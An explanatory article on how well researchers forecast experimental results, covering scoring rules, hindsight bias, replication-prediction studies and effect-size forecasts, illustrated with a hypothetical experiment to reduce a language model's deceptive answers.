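# Can alignment researchers forecast the results of their own experiments?

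## What a forecast of an experiment is and how it is scored

A forecast of an experiment is a probability or numerical estimate for its result, written down before anyone knows the result. Once the result is known, the forecast can be scored against it. Economists and psychologists have collected such forecasts for years, mostly about experiments on people. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, is also largely experimental. Researchers train a model in some new way and measure how its behaviour changes. They choose these experiments partly on hunches about the results, so the accuracy of those hunches matters.

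Suppose a team hopes a new training method will make a language model more honest. On a fixed set of test questions, the model currently gives deceptive answers 20% of the time. An answer counts as deceptive if the model contradicts it when it has no incentive to mislead. The team will train the model with the new method, ask the same questions again, and see whether the rate has at least halved, to 10% or lower.

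Before training starts, one researcher on the team writes down two forecasts. The first is a 70% probability that the new rate will be 10% or lower. The second is a best guess of 8%, with an 80% range from 4% to 14% that leaves a 10% chance on either side. The two forecasts have to agree because they come from the same belief. If her best guess is 8%, she can't also give only a 30% chance that the rate will be 10% or lower.

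If the rate comes out at 13%, it has not halved, so her probability of halving looks bad. But the result is inside her range, and the method removed about a third of the deceptive answers, which the yes-or-no question can't show. For this sort of reason, Eva Vivalt's *Forecasting Research Results* asks researchers for their whole spread of uncertainty as well as a best guess. Vivalt, an economist who helped build a platform for forecasts of social science experiments, grants that policymakers may find "will it work or not?" more natural. A threshold question is still the right one if the team will adopt the method only when the rate halves.

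### What the forecast is about

The researcher in the example is forecasting her own study. Much of the evidence on scientific forecasting concerns other targets, which are easy to confuse with this one.

In a replication forecast, another laboratory has already published a paper reporting that the method halves deception, and the forecaster judges whether the finding will appear again when someone repeats the study with new data. She can see the paper's sample size and statistics, so her task is mostly to judge whether the original result was due to chance.

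Forecasting the size of an effect in a new study is different because there may be no earlier result to check. The forecaster has to estimate how large the treatment's effect will be for a particular model and set of questions. Vivalt found that someone who uses a database of earlier programme evaluations to predict the effect in a new one should expect to be off by more than 100% of that effect. General expertise doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast either. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) bases the finding in its title on five studies in which behavioral scientists predicted experimental results.

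A researcher forecasting her own study knows things outsiders don't, such as how the pilot runs went and which parts of the code are unreliable. She also built the method and wants it to work. And she can change the study partway through, for instance by retraining until the number looks right, which someone forecasting a stranger's experiment can't do.

A good record of forecasting one kind of target is weak evidence of skill at forecasting another. Someone who is excellent at spotting weak papers can still be bad at estimating how large effects are. Someone who estimates effects well in other people's work may do worse when the experiment tests her own method.

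### Scoring a probability

The most common score for probabilities is the Brier score. Count the outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, take the gap between that and the stated probability, square it, and average over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect record scores 0, and always saying 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcome. The researcher who gave a 70% chance to a halving that didn't happen scores 0.7², or 0.49, on that question.

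One question shows very little, so suppose she says 80% ten times and is right six times. Each success adds 0.04 and each failure adds 0.64:

(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28

That is worse than the 0.25 a colleague would earn by answering 50% to everything without reading the questions. She was right more often than not, and she still lost, because she claimed more confidence than she had earned. Had she said 60% each time, she would have scored 0.24. (Ten forecasts are too few to convict her of overconfidence, though. Someone whose 80% forecasts really do come true 80% of the time will get six or fewer out of ten right about 12% of the time.)

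A score like this depends on both calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 80% of the things she calls 80% likely should happen. Resolution is how well her forecasts separate the cases that happen from those that don't. Her calibration is off by 20 percentage points, and her resolution is zero because she gave every experiment the same probability.

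The Brier score can be split the same way. When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, the score equals the uncertainty of the task, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution. The uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of cases that happened, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The penalty is the squared gap between 80% and 60%, which is 0.04, and the credit is zero, so the score is again 0.28. A colleague facing the same ten experiments might say 80% for five of them, of which four succeed, and 40% for the other five, of which two succeed. He would score 0.20, because he is perfectly calibrated and can tell the two groups apart.

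The Center for Open Science (COS) used this breakdown to analyze a public competition it launched in 2025, in which teams built automated methods to forecast whether published claims would replicate. In the first round, no team beat 0.25. The fifth of claims that the models rated highest replicated only four percentage points more often than the fifth they rated lowest, so the models had almost no resolution. In the second round, those rates were about 78% and 33%, and every team beat 0.25. In the third, the gap was still wide, at 61% and 29%, but only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. Poor calibration seems to be a large part of the reason, since claims that the models rated as near-certain replicated much less often than forecast. The third round also had only 41 claims to score, and they came from health research, while the first two rounds had drawn on social and behavioral claims more broadly.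 Even so, teams were forecasting replication in all three rounds, and their accuracy carried over poorly from one round to another.

COS suggests that the teams may have anchored on the wrong base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the result occurred. The share of claims that replicated was 52% in the first round, 55% in the second and 46% in the third. Because these rates are so close to one half, 0.25 is a fair benchmark here, but elsewhere it can be far too easy to beat. If only one in ten training methods has ever halved a model's deception rate, and that pattern holds, a person who says 10% every time will average 0.09. A researcher who scores 0.15 on those questions has beaten the 0.25 benchmark but done worse than that person. A group should therefore compare its forecasters with the base rate as well, although deciding which past cases are comparable takes judgment.

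The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is again better. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
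| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

The ten forecasts above have an average log score of 0.78, which is worse than the 0.69 from always saying 50%. They also do worse than 50% on the Brier score. The two scores differ most when an extreme forecast is wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 on that question but an infinite log score, and their average log score stays infinite however good their other forecasts are. A group that uses the log score therefore needs to bar forecasts of 0% and 100%. Under either score, forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe. If the true chance is 60%, saying 60% gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, saying 80% gives 0.28, and saying 100% gives 0.40.

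### Scoring a number

The simplest measure for a numerical forecast is the absolute error, the distance between the best guess and the result. The researcher guessed 8% and the rate was 13%, so she was off by 5 percentage points. A colleague who expected the method to do nothing would have guessed 20% and been off by 7. Like the base rate, the colleague's error provides a baseline for judging the researcher's. Before averaging errors from experiments with different units, a group has to put them on a common scale, such as standard deviations.

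The absolute error doesn't account for how sure she was, so a second measure is the share of her ranges that contain the result. Eight in ten of her 80% ranges should contain it, and if only five in ten do, her ranges are too narrow. She could raise this share just by widening her ranges, since a range from 0% to 100% always contains a deception rate, so the share is informative only alongside the width of the ranges.

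The choice of measure can change which forecasters look good. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found that experts as a group forecast better than non-experts, except when forecasts were scored on how well they ranked the treatments from weakest to strongest. A team that only wants to know which of five methods to try first should score forecasts on ranking.

### Why the forecast has to come first

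Forecasts need to be collected before the forecasters know the result, because people who know a result tend to overrate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) ran the classic test with scientific results, in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. Everyone read how a study was designed. The hindsight group then learned the result, while the foresight group considered the same result only as a possibility. According to a summary by Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, the people who knew the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the study more likely to produce it again. Across three experiments, Slovic and Fischhoff also found that making people consider how the study might have come out otherwise reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

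In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's experiments with 608 people. Those who knew the result gave it ratings that were on average 0.40 standard deviations higher than the ratings from those who didn't. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the typical person who knew the result gave it a higher rating than about two-thirds of those who didn't.

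The evidence is mixed. Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, and found little hindsight bias. They suspect they removed the bias by asking everyone to explain an alternative outcome before giving ratings. Their groups were also so small that, on any one study description, the experiments would miss an effect of 0.40 about half the time. Fischhoff's (1975) experiment on historical events, in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, has been replicated once, and two other attempts failed.

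For a research group, the more pressing worry is how people remember their own forecasts. Fischhoff (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, examined the probabilities that people later remember having given. His later essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* reports that people remember their forecasts as better than they were, and that warning them about this bias has little effect. Whether this holds for scientists and their own studies is less certain than most people assume. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes Hartmut Blank and colleagues, who complained in 2026 that open-science advocates have "taken for granted" both the bias and the need for preregistration (filing hypotheses and methods in advance) to guard against it.

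Even a modest distortion would spoil the scores, however. If someone said 60% and remembers saying 75%, her Brier score on a success falls from 0.16 to 0.06, and if she never gave a number, she can't be scored. *Hindsight bias*, an essay in the online sequence *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*, argues that the test of a model is how much probability it gave to what happened, which is the quantity people inflate afterwards.

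### What the forecasts are for

*Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) proposed three uses for forecasts of research results. The most basic is to help readers interpret a finding. Readers judge a finding partly by how much it surprises them, but nobody systematically records what a field believed before the study or how its views changed afterwards. If the new training method halved deception, it would be worth knowing that thirty alignment researchers had given it a 25% chance of doing so. Vivalt adds in *Predicting research results can mean better science and better advice* (The Conversation) that a surprise can also be a warning of a flaw in the study's design.

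Forecasts could also reduce the bias against null results, or findings of no clear effect. Journals often reject these as uninteresting, and critics say they already knew the answer. Recorded forecasts let researchers compare their result with what experts expected, rather than with zero, the usual comparison. If the deception rate stays at 20% when the average forecast was 9%, the lack of an effect is a surprise worth reporting. An anecdote supports this idea. Replying to a summary of DellaVigna and colleagues' article, Marc Winokur described a child-welfare trial in which officials had expected no harm to children's safety and other stakeholders had expected some. The trial found no difference in safety, and Winokur said people accepted the result more readily because of those earlier expectations.

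The remaining use is to get better at forecasting and then to design better experiments. DellaVigna and colleagues imagine a research team that advises a city on recruiting a more diverse police force. The team has a dozen ideas for reaching minority applicants but a sample large enough to test only three. It has recorded its members' forecasts for several years, so it can combine their forecasts for the new ideas and give more weight to its superforecasters, the members whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. It can then drop the ideas that are unlikely to succeed, or favour those with a high value of information, meaning those whose results would most improve the city's decision.

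Vivalt points out that a team that wants help with its design needs to see the forecasts before it runs the study, while a team that wants to defend a null result should not look at them until the analysis is done. In the second case, an outside party should hold the time-stamped forecasts. The police example also assumes much more than the other two uses, because dropping nine of twelve ideas based on forecasts makes sense only if the forecasts are accurate. A surprising result is informative even if the forecasters were poor, because it corrects what people believed.

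## What accuracy to expect when predicting whether a published finding replicates

When researchers predict whether a published social science finding will replicate, they are usually right between 60% and 75% of the time. About half of such findings do replicate, so this is better than guessing. But their forecasts tend to be too optimistic, and a simple rule based on the original p-value does about as well. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were really no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.)

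### How researchers run these studies

Suppose a paper reports that people give less to charity when they feel rushed. To test that claim, a replication team plans to repeat the study with new participants and asks the original authors to comment on the plan. The team also sets a criterion for success, which for most teams is a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

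Before the replication results are public, other researchers read the paper and the replication plan and forecast whether the finding will replicate. In a survey, each researcher gives a probability. In a prediction market, they trade contracts that pay one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't, and the organizers later exchange the tokens for money. A trader who gives the finding a 60% chance expects to profit by buying at 0.40, and her purchase pushes the price up. When trading closes, usually after about two weeks, the organizers treat the final price as the group's probability.

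A replication needs high statistical power, which is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. With 90% power to detect an effect of the original size, a replication will miss one in ten real effects of that size. It will miss more if the original study exaggerated the effect, and each miss counts against forecasters who correctly believed the effect was real. The Social Science Replication Project, which repeated experiments from *Science* and *Nature*, therefore collected more data whenever a first attempt failed, until it had 90% power to detect an effect half the original size.

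Most of these studies report how often forecasters were right, counting a forecast of 50% or more as a prediction of replication and anything lower as a prediction of failure. This treats 51% and 99% as the same forecast, so correlations and Brier scores are a useful check.

### Forecasts in psychology and economics

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts from four replication projects covering 103 findings. Just under half replicated, so someone who always guessed "fails" would have been right 51% of the time. Market prices were right 73% of the time and average survey answers 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation with outcomes was 0.58 for prices and 0.56 for survey answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

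*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasters on classic experiments in social psychology and decision-making. The typical original paper had over 1,000 citations. Sixteen of the 28 findings replicated. The market and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, only two more than always guessing "replicates" would have.

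The table below lists the four pooled projects and the 28 classics separately. The last column shows the score from predicting the same outcome for every finding, using whichever outcome turned out to be more common. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knew beforehand which outcome that would be.

| Findings | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Always the commoner answer |
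|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology papers from 2008 | 40 | 37.5% | 70% | 58% | 62.5% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Science* and *Nature* experiments | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| Psychology classics | 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% | 57% |

The forecasters did very well on the *Science* and *Nature* experiments. They did no better than a constant guess in economics, and the survey did slightly worse than a constant guess on the 2008 psychology papers. With only 18 to 40 findings per set, much of the variation between sets could be luck. For the classics, the correlations with the outcomes were lower than in the pooled data, at 0.43 for the market and 0.26 for the survey. The market's Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's was 0.24, while guessing 57% every time would have scored 0.245.

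Forecasters were too optimistic in both studies. In the pooled data, the average market price was 63% and the average survey answer 61%, but only 49% of the findings replicated. For the classics, the averages were 70% and 65%, and 57% replicated. Because of this optimism, a forecast of failure is more reliable than a forecast of success. Of the 31 pooled findings that the market priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, as did 25 of the 72 that it priced higher. Gordon and colleagues caution that some of the failed replications may have missed real effects, which would make the pessimistic forecasts look better than they were.

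Markets are harder to run than surveys, and a research group that can't easily run a market probably loses little accuracy by using a survey. Gordon and colleagues found that market prices had a clearly lower average absolute error than survey answers, 0.38 against 0.42. But when the outcome is yes or no, an exaggerated forecast can have a lower expected absolute error than an honest one. If a finding has a 60% chance of replicating, a forecast of 60% has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.40. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so they would have had an advantage on this measure even without better information. Chandrashekar and colleagues found a similar gap in absolute error but no clear difference in Brier scores, which don't reward exaggeration.

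### The SCORE programme

The largest test so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded from 2019. It published its main results in April 2026. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part and sampled claims from 3,900 papers in 62 social and behavioural science journals.

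*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of 164 of these papers. By the usual rule, 49% succeeded. The median effect size fell from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Squaring these correlations shows that the typical effect explained about 6% of the variation in the outcome originally and 1% in the replications. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small replication samples can't explain most of the failures unless the original effects were exaggerated.

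Tyner and colleagues applied 13 rules for judging whether a finding had replicated, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the rule. The highest rate came from combining the original and new data and checking whether the effect was still there. The lowest came from requiring the original effect to fall inside the replication's margin of error. A forecaster who expected half the papers to replicate could therefore look well calibrated, far too optimistic or far too pessimistic, depending on the rule used.

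Two teams collected human forecasts for about 3,000 papers. Replication Markets ran surveys and prediction markets with prizes, and repliCATS had small groups discuss each claim before giving final probabilities. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) scored both teams against 37 high-powered replications. The best accuracy was 76% for Replication Markets (28 of 37 papers) and 78% for repliCATS (29 of 37). Always guessing "fails" would have been right for 51% of all 164 papers with replication results, or about 19 of the 37 if those 37 were typical.

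However, these are the best scores from several ways of combining the forecasts. The median score was 73% for Replication Markets and 68% for repliCATS, with a low of 59% for repliCATS. The repliCATS dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, contains group forecasts from 38 formulas, and the best score from that many formulas on 37 papers will be partly due to luck. Even a single score of 73% on 37 papers has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. A group planning its own scheme should therefore expect accuracy near the medians.

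The two teams ranked papers equally well. Given one paper that replicated and one that didn't, each team had about a 76% chance of giving the higher forecast to the paper that replicated. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison of SCORE's human and machine forecasts with replication outcomes. It found a median correlation of only 0.23, with a range from −0.10 to 0.47, whereas the pooled markets had reached 0.58 on a narrower set of experiments.

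### Whether expertise helps

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) compared beginners with experienced forecasters. The beginners were undergraduates with almost no publications. The experienced group averaged eight publications and had taken far more courses in statistics and research methods. Both groups judged claims from papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. Of the 29 claims with a sufficiently powerful replication, 19 replicated.

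After discussion, the beginners' individual forecasts were right 69% of the time and the experienced group's 61%. Always guessing "replicates" would have been right 66% of the time. The beginners' lead probably doesn't mean much. They gave higher probabilities across the board, which helps when two-thirds of the claims replicate. The two groups were also nearly tied on a measure that used the full probabilities. Neither group's forecasts clearly correlated with the outcomes. Marcoci and colleagues also found no reliable link between accuracy and either experience with preregistration or scores on a statistics quiz.

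Experience here meant skill at judging social science in general rather than knowledge of the particular topic. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, surveyed people closer to the subject, asking 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees about mouse experiments that another project was repeating. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a replication would again find a significant effect. None of the five replications with results did. The researchers' average Brier score on this question was 0.55, more than twice the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time (lower is better). On average, they gave a 50% chance that the effect would be as large as the original.

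Researchers did worse on papers close to their own work, with a Brier score of 0.61 compared with 0.52 on other papers, although that gap could be due to chance. People who felt more confident were also less accurate. Researchers with stronger publication and citation records did better because they were more pessimistic.

All five replications failed, so the study can't show who has real forecasting skill. A forecaster who doubted every finding would have scored well, and so would one who could tell weak papers from strong ones. It does show that specialists can be badly overoptimistic about findings in their own field. They may have trusted the original papers too much or underestimated how hard it is for another laboratory to reproduce the methods. Critics questioned whether the replications were faithful to the originals, and observers considered two of the replications uninterpretable.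 Forecasters of a technical experiment likewise have to judge both whether the idea is right and whether the team can carry out the experiment.

### Which cues carry the information

The original p-value is the most useful cue in these studies. In the pooled data, Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the prediction markets. A comparison on the blog Replication Index found that this rule does nearly as well as the markets.

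*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) built a forecast from the original p-value and an estimate of how large true effects tend to be in each field. The forecast had a better Brier score than prediction markets, despite using far less information. For the COVID-19 claims, a separate team ran a market whose opening prices came from the original p-values alone. The opening prices were right on 76% of the claims and the final prices on 69%. The difference is two claims, so trading may not have reduced accuracy, but it didn't obviously improve it.

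The p-value helps predict replication because results that barely reach significance are often lucky. If a study gets a p-value of 0.05 and its estimate of the effect is correct, a repeat of the same size has about a 50% chance of reaching significance, since half of all repeats would find a weaker effect. But significant results tend to overstate the true effect, so the real chance is usually lower. Vu and Faridani estimate it at between 10% and 25%, depending on the field. In experimental economics, the chance is 25% for a p-value of 0.05 and 40% for 0.01, and it reaches 80% only when the p-value is below 0.00006.

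Prior plausibility, or how likely the effect was before anyone ran the original study, also matters. Imagine a field in which each study has 80% power if the effect is real, and suppose that only one hypothesis in ten is true. A p-value of exactly 0.05 is about 2.4 times as likely if the effect is real as it is if there is no effect. The odds that the effect is real therefore go from 1 to 9 up to 2.4 to 9, which is a probability of 21%. A real effect has an 80% chance of replicating, and a nonexistent one has a 2.5% chance of coming out significant in the right direction by luck:

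0.21 × 0.80 + 0.79 × 0.025 = 0.19

The same calculation gives very different answers for a stronger result or a more plausible hypothesis.

| Chance the effect is real before the original study | Chance of replicating if p = 0.05 | Chance of replicating if p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 60% |
| 50% | 57% | 77% |

The sample sizes of both the original study and the replication affect whether a finding replicates. A small original study can reach significance only by finding a large effect, which is then more likely to be exaggerated. Vu and Faridani found that differences in typical sample size explain most of the differences in replicability between the literatures they examined. Replications usually have larger samples than the original studies, and in three large projects this raised the expected success rate by about a third. A forecaster who doesn't know how large the replication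 will be therefore lacks important information.

People without training can use some of this information. Marcoci and colleagues describe an experiment in which laypeople judged whether 27 psychology findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, so plausibility alone may have helped them a little. Those who also learned how strong the original evidence was were right 67% of the time.

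Most of this information is missing when the experiment is new. The team from the first section, which wants to halve its model's deception rate, has no original p-value. It knows how many test questions it will use, but it can't calculate its power without guessing the effect size, which is what it is trying to forecast. That leaves prior plausibility and whatever the team has learned from pilot runs. One test suggests that new experiments could be much harder to forecast. Marcoci and colleagues cite 22 experiments that checked whether established theories held in a new setting. Markets and surveys were both right only 50% of the time. A 70% success rate on replications is therefore a poor guide to how well alignment researchers will forecast the results of untested methods.

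### Machine forecasts

SCORE also funded three automated systems: MACROSCORE, A+ and Synthetic Markets, which used trading bots in place of people. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports that none of them could tell the claims that would replicate from those that wouldn't. The developers had few replication outcomes to learn from, so they designed the systems to predict human experts' judgments instead. The systems did reproduce the overall spread of those judgments moderately well.

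Combining people with bots may improve accuracy. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained bots on 402 replication outcomes and had people trade alongside them on 30 new findings. The mixed markets matched or beat bot-only markets except in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so these comparisons are not very informative.

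The Predicting Replicability Challenge, the Center for Open Science competition from the first section, tested automated methods on a larger scale. The table shows how many teams beat the 0.25 benchmark.

| Round | Teams | Claims scored | Share that replicated | Teams beating 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 |

These counts slightly overstate the teams' accuracy because they use each team's best set of forecasts, which nobody could identify until the outcomes were known.

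The failure in round 1 is puzzling, because teams should have been able to beat 50% if the p-value is such a good cue. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), they received hundreds of earlier replication outcomes to train on, and the effect size and p-value of each new claim where available. Perhaps they used the p-values badly. The p-value may also be a weaker cue in the SCORE papers, which cover many more fields than the earlier projects and often analyse existing data instead of running an experiment. A cutoff of 0.005 may therefore not work as well outside experimental psychology and economics.

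Before round 2, the organizers released the outcomes from round 1, and every team then scored below 0.25. The claims in both rounds came from SCORE, so the teams could learn from cases much like the ones they had to forecast. But the Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before it considers them a workable way to evaluate research.

The base rate that COS thinks teams may have anchored on in round 3 was about 10 percentage points too high. That would have worsened their scores only slightly, because adding 10 points to all of an otherwise well-calibrated team's forecasts raises its Brier score by 0.1², or 0.01. This could move a team across the benchmark, from 0.245 to 0.255, but it can't explain the much worse scores that some teams got. Overconfidence about individual claims raises the score far more. A team that gives 95% to claims that replicate 60% of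 the time adds 0.35², or about 0.12, to its average score on those claims.

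## What accuracy to expect when predicting effects in a new experiment

Researchers' average forecast for a new experiment usually gives some idea of which treatments will work best, but it is a worse guide to how large the effects will be. Researchers tend to overestimate how well treatments work, and in some studies predicting no effect at all would have been more accurate.

### The button-pressing study

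The most detailed evidence from a single experiment comes from DellaVigna and Pope. They recruited nearly 10,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person earned $1 for alternately pressing the "a" and "b" keys for 10 minutes, and scored a point for every pair.

DellaVigna and Pope randomly assigned these people to 18 treatments, which differed in little more than one paragraph of the instructions. In some treatments, people earned a bonus for their points, promptly or after a delay. In others, they earned money for the Red Cross with their points or read a comparison with other participants. Each treatment had about 550 people, so the average scores were precise enough that chance could explain only a small part of a forecaster's errors.

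DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the average scores for three treatments: no bonus, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points. The experts then forecast the average score for each of the other 15 treatments, with cash prizes for accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope didn't look at those 15 results until the experts had finished.

The average of the 208 forecasts was very accurate. It missed by 94 points per treatment, about 5% of the average score, and its correlation with the results was 0.77. It missed by more than 200 points for only one treatment, which had very low pay. It also correctly ranked all six treatments in which people earned no bonus for themselves.

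Individual experts did much worse, missing by 8% on average, or about 170 points, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them. Averaging helps when people err in different directions. If the true score is 2,000 and two experts say 1,800 and 2,150, their average is off by only 25. If both guess too high, at 2,150 and 2,250, their average is off by 200, and the expert who said 2,150 is closer. In several treatments, most experts beat the average forecast, but hardly any did so over all 15. Averaging just five experts, rather than all 208, already improved accuracy a lot.

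These results were unusually easy to forecast, and someone forecasting a new training method will rarely have as much help as these experts did. The three known scores showed how strongly people responded to money. The experts also answered on a slider that ran from 1,000 to 2,500 points, although scores up to 3,500 were possible, so the scale was a hint. Question format usually matters little, but DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt's *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (2020) found higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range.

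### Who forecasts well

In the button-pressing study, none of the usual signs of expertise was associated with better forecasts. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and heavily cited experts less accurate than others. An expert's field made no difference. Experts who had written a paper on a treatment's topic, or had used Mechanical Turk for research, were no more accurate than those who hadn't. PhD students in economics were at least as accurate as the academics. The experts had expected highly cited colleagues to do better and PhD students to do worse.

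People outside economics research were less accurate. DellaVigna and Pope collected the same forecasts from 158 undergraduates, 160 MBA students and 762 Mechanical Turk workers. The undergraduates' errors were somewhat larger than the experts', the MBA students' were clearly larger, and the online workers' were much larger. But all three groups ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. In each group, the typical person's ranking had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true ranking. The online workers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the experts' average.

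A forecaster can rank treatments well while being wrong about the general level of the scores. Suppose three treatments produce scores of 1,900, 2,000 and 2,100, and someone forecasts 1,500, 1,600 and 1,700. She is off by 400 points every time, but her ranking is perfect. The online workers made this kind of mistake far more often than the experts did.

The success of non-experts may not carry over to other experiments. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households to predict the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate than the economists about both the average outcomes and the treatment effects. Misjudging the general level of outcomes can't explain the households' lower accuracy on treatment effects, because that error cancels out when one group's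 outcome is subtracted from another's.

The best sign of a good forecaster was accuracy on another question. DellaVigna and Pope found that non-experts who were 100 points more accurate on one treatment with a simple payment were on average 30 points more accurate on the others. Among experts, the difference was only 9 points. They then combined this measure with others, such as confidence and time spent on the survey, to pick out likely superforecasters. The top fifth of undergraduates and PhD students beat the experts by 15% when tested on data that wasn't used to create the selection rule. A research group could screen its forecasters in a similar way, using a few experiments whose results they haven't seen.

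### Forecasts from 100 projects

One experiment with one simple task can't show how accurate forecasts usually are. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analyzed all 100 projects that researchers posted on the Social Science Prediction Platform between 2020 and 2024. They had 53,298 forecasts, and results for 66 of the projects. Many of the questions concern real programmes, such as a financial education campaign on Italian television, or training and cash payments for refugees in Kenya.

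On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects. The average forecast still predicted the actual effect quite well, in that treatments with higher forecasts tended to have larger effects.

Expertise again made little difference. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but experts in a project's field were no more accurate than other forecasters. A paid panel of repeat forecasters did better than other users, but repeat forecasters in general did not. Practice alone therefore probably doesn't explain the panel's lead. Some people were consistently more accurate than others across projects.

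In the 100-project study, people who felt surer of their forecasts were less accurate on average, as was the case among the cancer researchers in the previous section. In the button-pressing study, PhD students, MBA students and online workers were more accurate when they were more confident. A thread by Vivalt on the 100-project study suggests how to reconcile these findings. She and DellaVigna followed the same people across projects and found that the link between confidence and lower accuracy came from persistently overconfident forecasters. When they compared each person's forecasts with one another, the more confident forecasts were slightly more accurate.

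A research group should not give more weight to whichever forecaster sounds most certain, but it may learn a little from which of her own forecasts a researcher feels surest about. Suppose one forecaster rates his confidence in two predictions at 9 and 8 out of 10, and misses by 10 and 12 percentage points, respectively. Another rates hers at 5 and 4, and misses by 4 and 6 points. Each does better on the prediction they feel surer about, but the more confident forecaster is much less accurate overall.

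### Shrinking a forecast

If forecasters usually overestimate effects, a group can correct for this by moving each forecast towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. Vivalt recommends cutting predicted effects by about half.

The researcher in the first section expects her training method to cut the rate of deceptive answers from 20% to 8%, a fall of 12 percentage points. Halving that fall to 6 points gives a corrected forecast of 14%. The correction applies to the change because halving the final rate, to 4%, would make the forecast even more optimistic. The corrected forecast is well above 10%, so the method will probably not halve the rate.

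Shrinkage can improve forecasts even when people aren't optimistic, because part of the difference between a high forecast and a low one is noise. The treatment with the highest forecast among twenty is probably a good one, but its forecast is probably too high. Averaging more people's forecasts reduces this noise, so a crowd's forecast needs less correction for it than one person's.

DellaVigna and Vivalt also give more weight to forecasters with a record of accuracy, and a revised abstract of their paper describes how the corrected forecasts can increase an experiment's statistical power. Halving the effect an experiment is designed to detect quadruples the sample it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 98 people in each, and for an effect of 0.2 it needs about 392. A team that plans for 0.4 when the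 true effect is 0.2 will have only about a 29% chance of a significant result, and may well conclude that its treatment doesn't work.

One half is a reasonable starting point, but there is no reason for it to hold everywhere. In the button-pressing study, the average forecasts varied less from treatment to treatment than the actual scores did, so halving the predicted differences would have made them worse. The three known scores may have kept the experts' expectations in check. A group with its own record can estimate its own correction. For each past experiment, it multiplies the predicted effect by the actual effect, adds up these products, and divides by the sum of the squared predicted effects:

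shrinkage factor = Σ (predicted effect × actual effect) / Σ (predicted effect)²

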